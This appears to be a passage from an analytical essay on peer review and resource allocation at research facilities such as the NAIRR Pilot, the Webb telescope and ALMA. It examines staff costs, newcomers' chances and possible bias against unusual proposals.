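Staff costs may be a bigger obstacle than the price of GPUs, because the NAIRR Pilot leaves applicants to find money for staff elsewhere. Suppose a project needs 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $10,000 at $2 an hour, and half a year of a doctoral student's time. If the student's full cost is $80,000 a year, that time costs $40,000, so the free computing covers only a fifth of the total.

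Other funders therefore do some of NAIRR's selecting. Antypas reports that NAIRR's researchers had support from 11 federal agencies, as well as foundations and nonprofits. A researcher whose idea all these funders have rejected will struggle to use free GPU-hours, even if NAIRR's reviewers like the idea. NSF started more than 20 funded projects and pilots alongside the programme in its first year, but NAIRR had approved 350 projects by then. A small fund for the salaries of people who win computing time but have no grant would probably bring in more new researchers than the same sum spent on GPUs.

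### Do newcomers have a fair chance?

NAIRR has judged teams on their experience since its first call, and Michael and Middelkoop say that requests commonly fail to show the team can work at the scale it is asking for. This is fair to check, because an inexperienced team can waste a lot of machine time. But researchers get that experience by using large machines, and researchers at wealthy universities are more likely to have access to them. NAIRR's start-up awards help, as long as newcomers hear about them.

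Webb's reviewers can't favour experienced teams so directly, because they rank proposals without knowing who wrote them. In Cycle 5, 111 of the 240 people who led an accepted proposal (46%) had never led a Webb programme before. That is a high share for a telescope in its fifth round, so the same small group isn't winning every year.

The percentage of successful proposals led by newcomers doesn't show that they have an equal chance, because that depends on how many of them applied. If newcomers led 40% of all submitted proposals, their success rate was about 1.3 times that of experienced leads. If they led 60%, it was a little under 0.6 times that of experienced leads. STScI could settle the question by publishing the percentage of all submitted proposals that newcomers led. Some of these newcomers may also have used Webb on someone else's team, or have led Hubble programmes for decades.

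### Do panels reject unusual ideas?

There is little direct evidence from telescopes or computing centres on whether reviewers turn down good ideas for being unorthodox, as the philosopher Donald Gillies argues they do. STScI releases details only of accepted proposals, so outsiders can't compare them with rejected ones. ALMA's top-ranked proposals cover most of its scientific keywords, which is weak evidence that reviewers accept a wide range of subjects. Keywords don't measure originality, though, because a strange idea about a popular kind of galaxy would have the same keywords as an ordinary one.

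The way facilities combine grades could work against unusual proposals even if no reviewer is biased. Suppose ten reviewers each rank ten proposals. Five put a bold proposal first and five put it ninth, so its average rank is 5. A safer proposal that everyone puts fourth averages 4 and beats it. At Webb, panels discuss only the top third or so by preliminary grade, so the bold proposal's supporters might never argue for it. Sharp splits like this are common in ALMA's rankings.

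But disagreement among reviewers doesn't prove that a proposal is original. Reviewers also disagree when only some of them notice a flaw, and Patat's analysis of ESO's grades suggests that much of the disagreement is random. A facility that favoured divisive proposals would accept many bad ones.

Some programmes openly discourage risk. NAIRR's criteria include feasibility, the team's experience and the potential for near-term progress, all of which favour projects likely to work. DOE's ALCC programme, by contrast, seeks risky research. Directors can also give discretionary time to ideas that a panel would mark down, although the decision is then subject to one person's prejudices instead of the panel's.

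A facility could test for bias against unusual ideas by asking reviewers to rate how unusual each proposal is, separately from how good it is, and then following the accepted projects for several years. If panels hold unusual ideas to a higher standard, then among projects that were barely accepted, the unusual ones should turn out better on average than the conventional ones. If the two groups turn out about the same, the panels are probably treating both fairly. The comparison would need many projects, because a few great successes could dominate the average.
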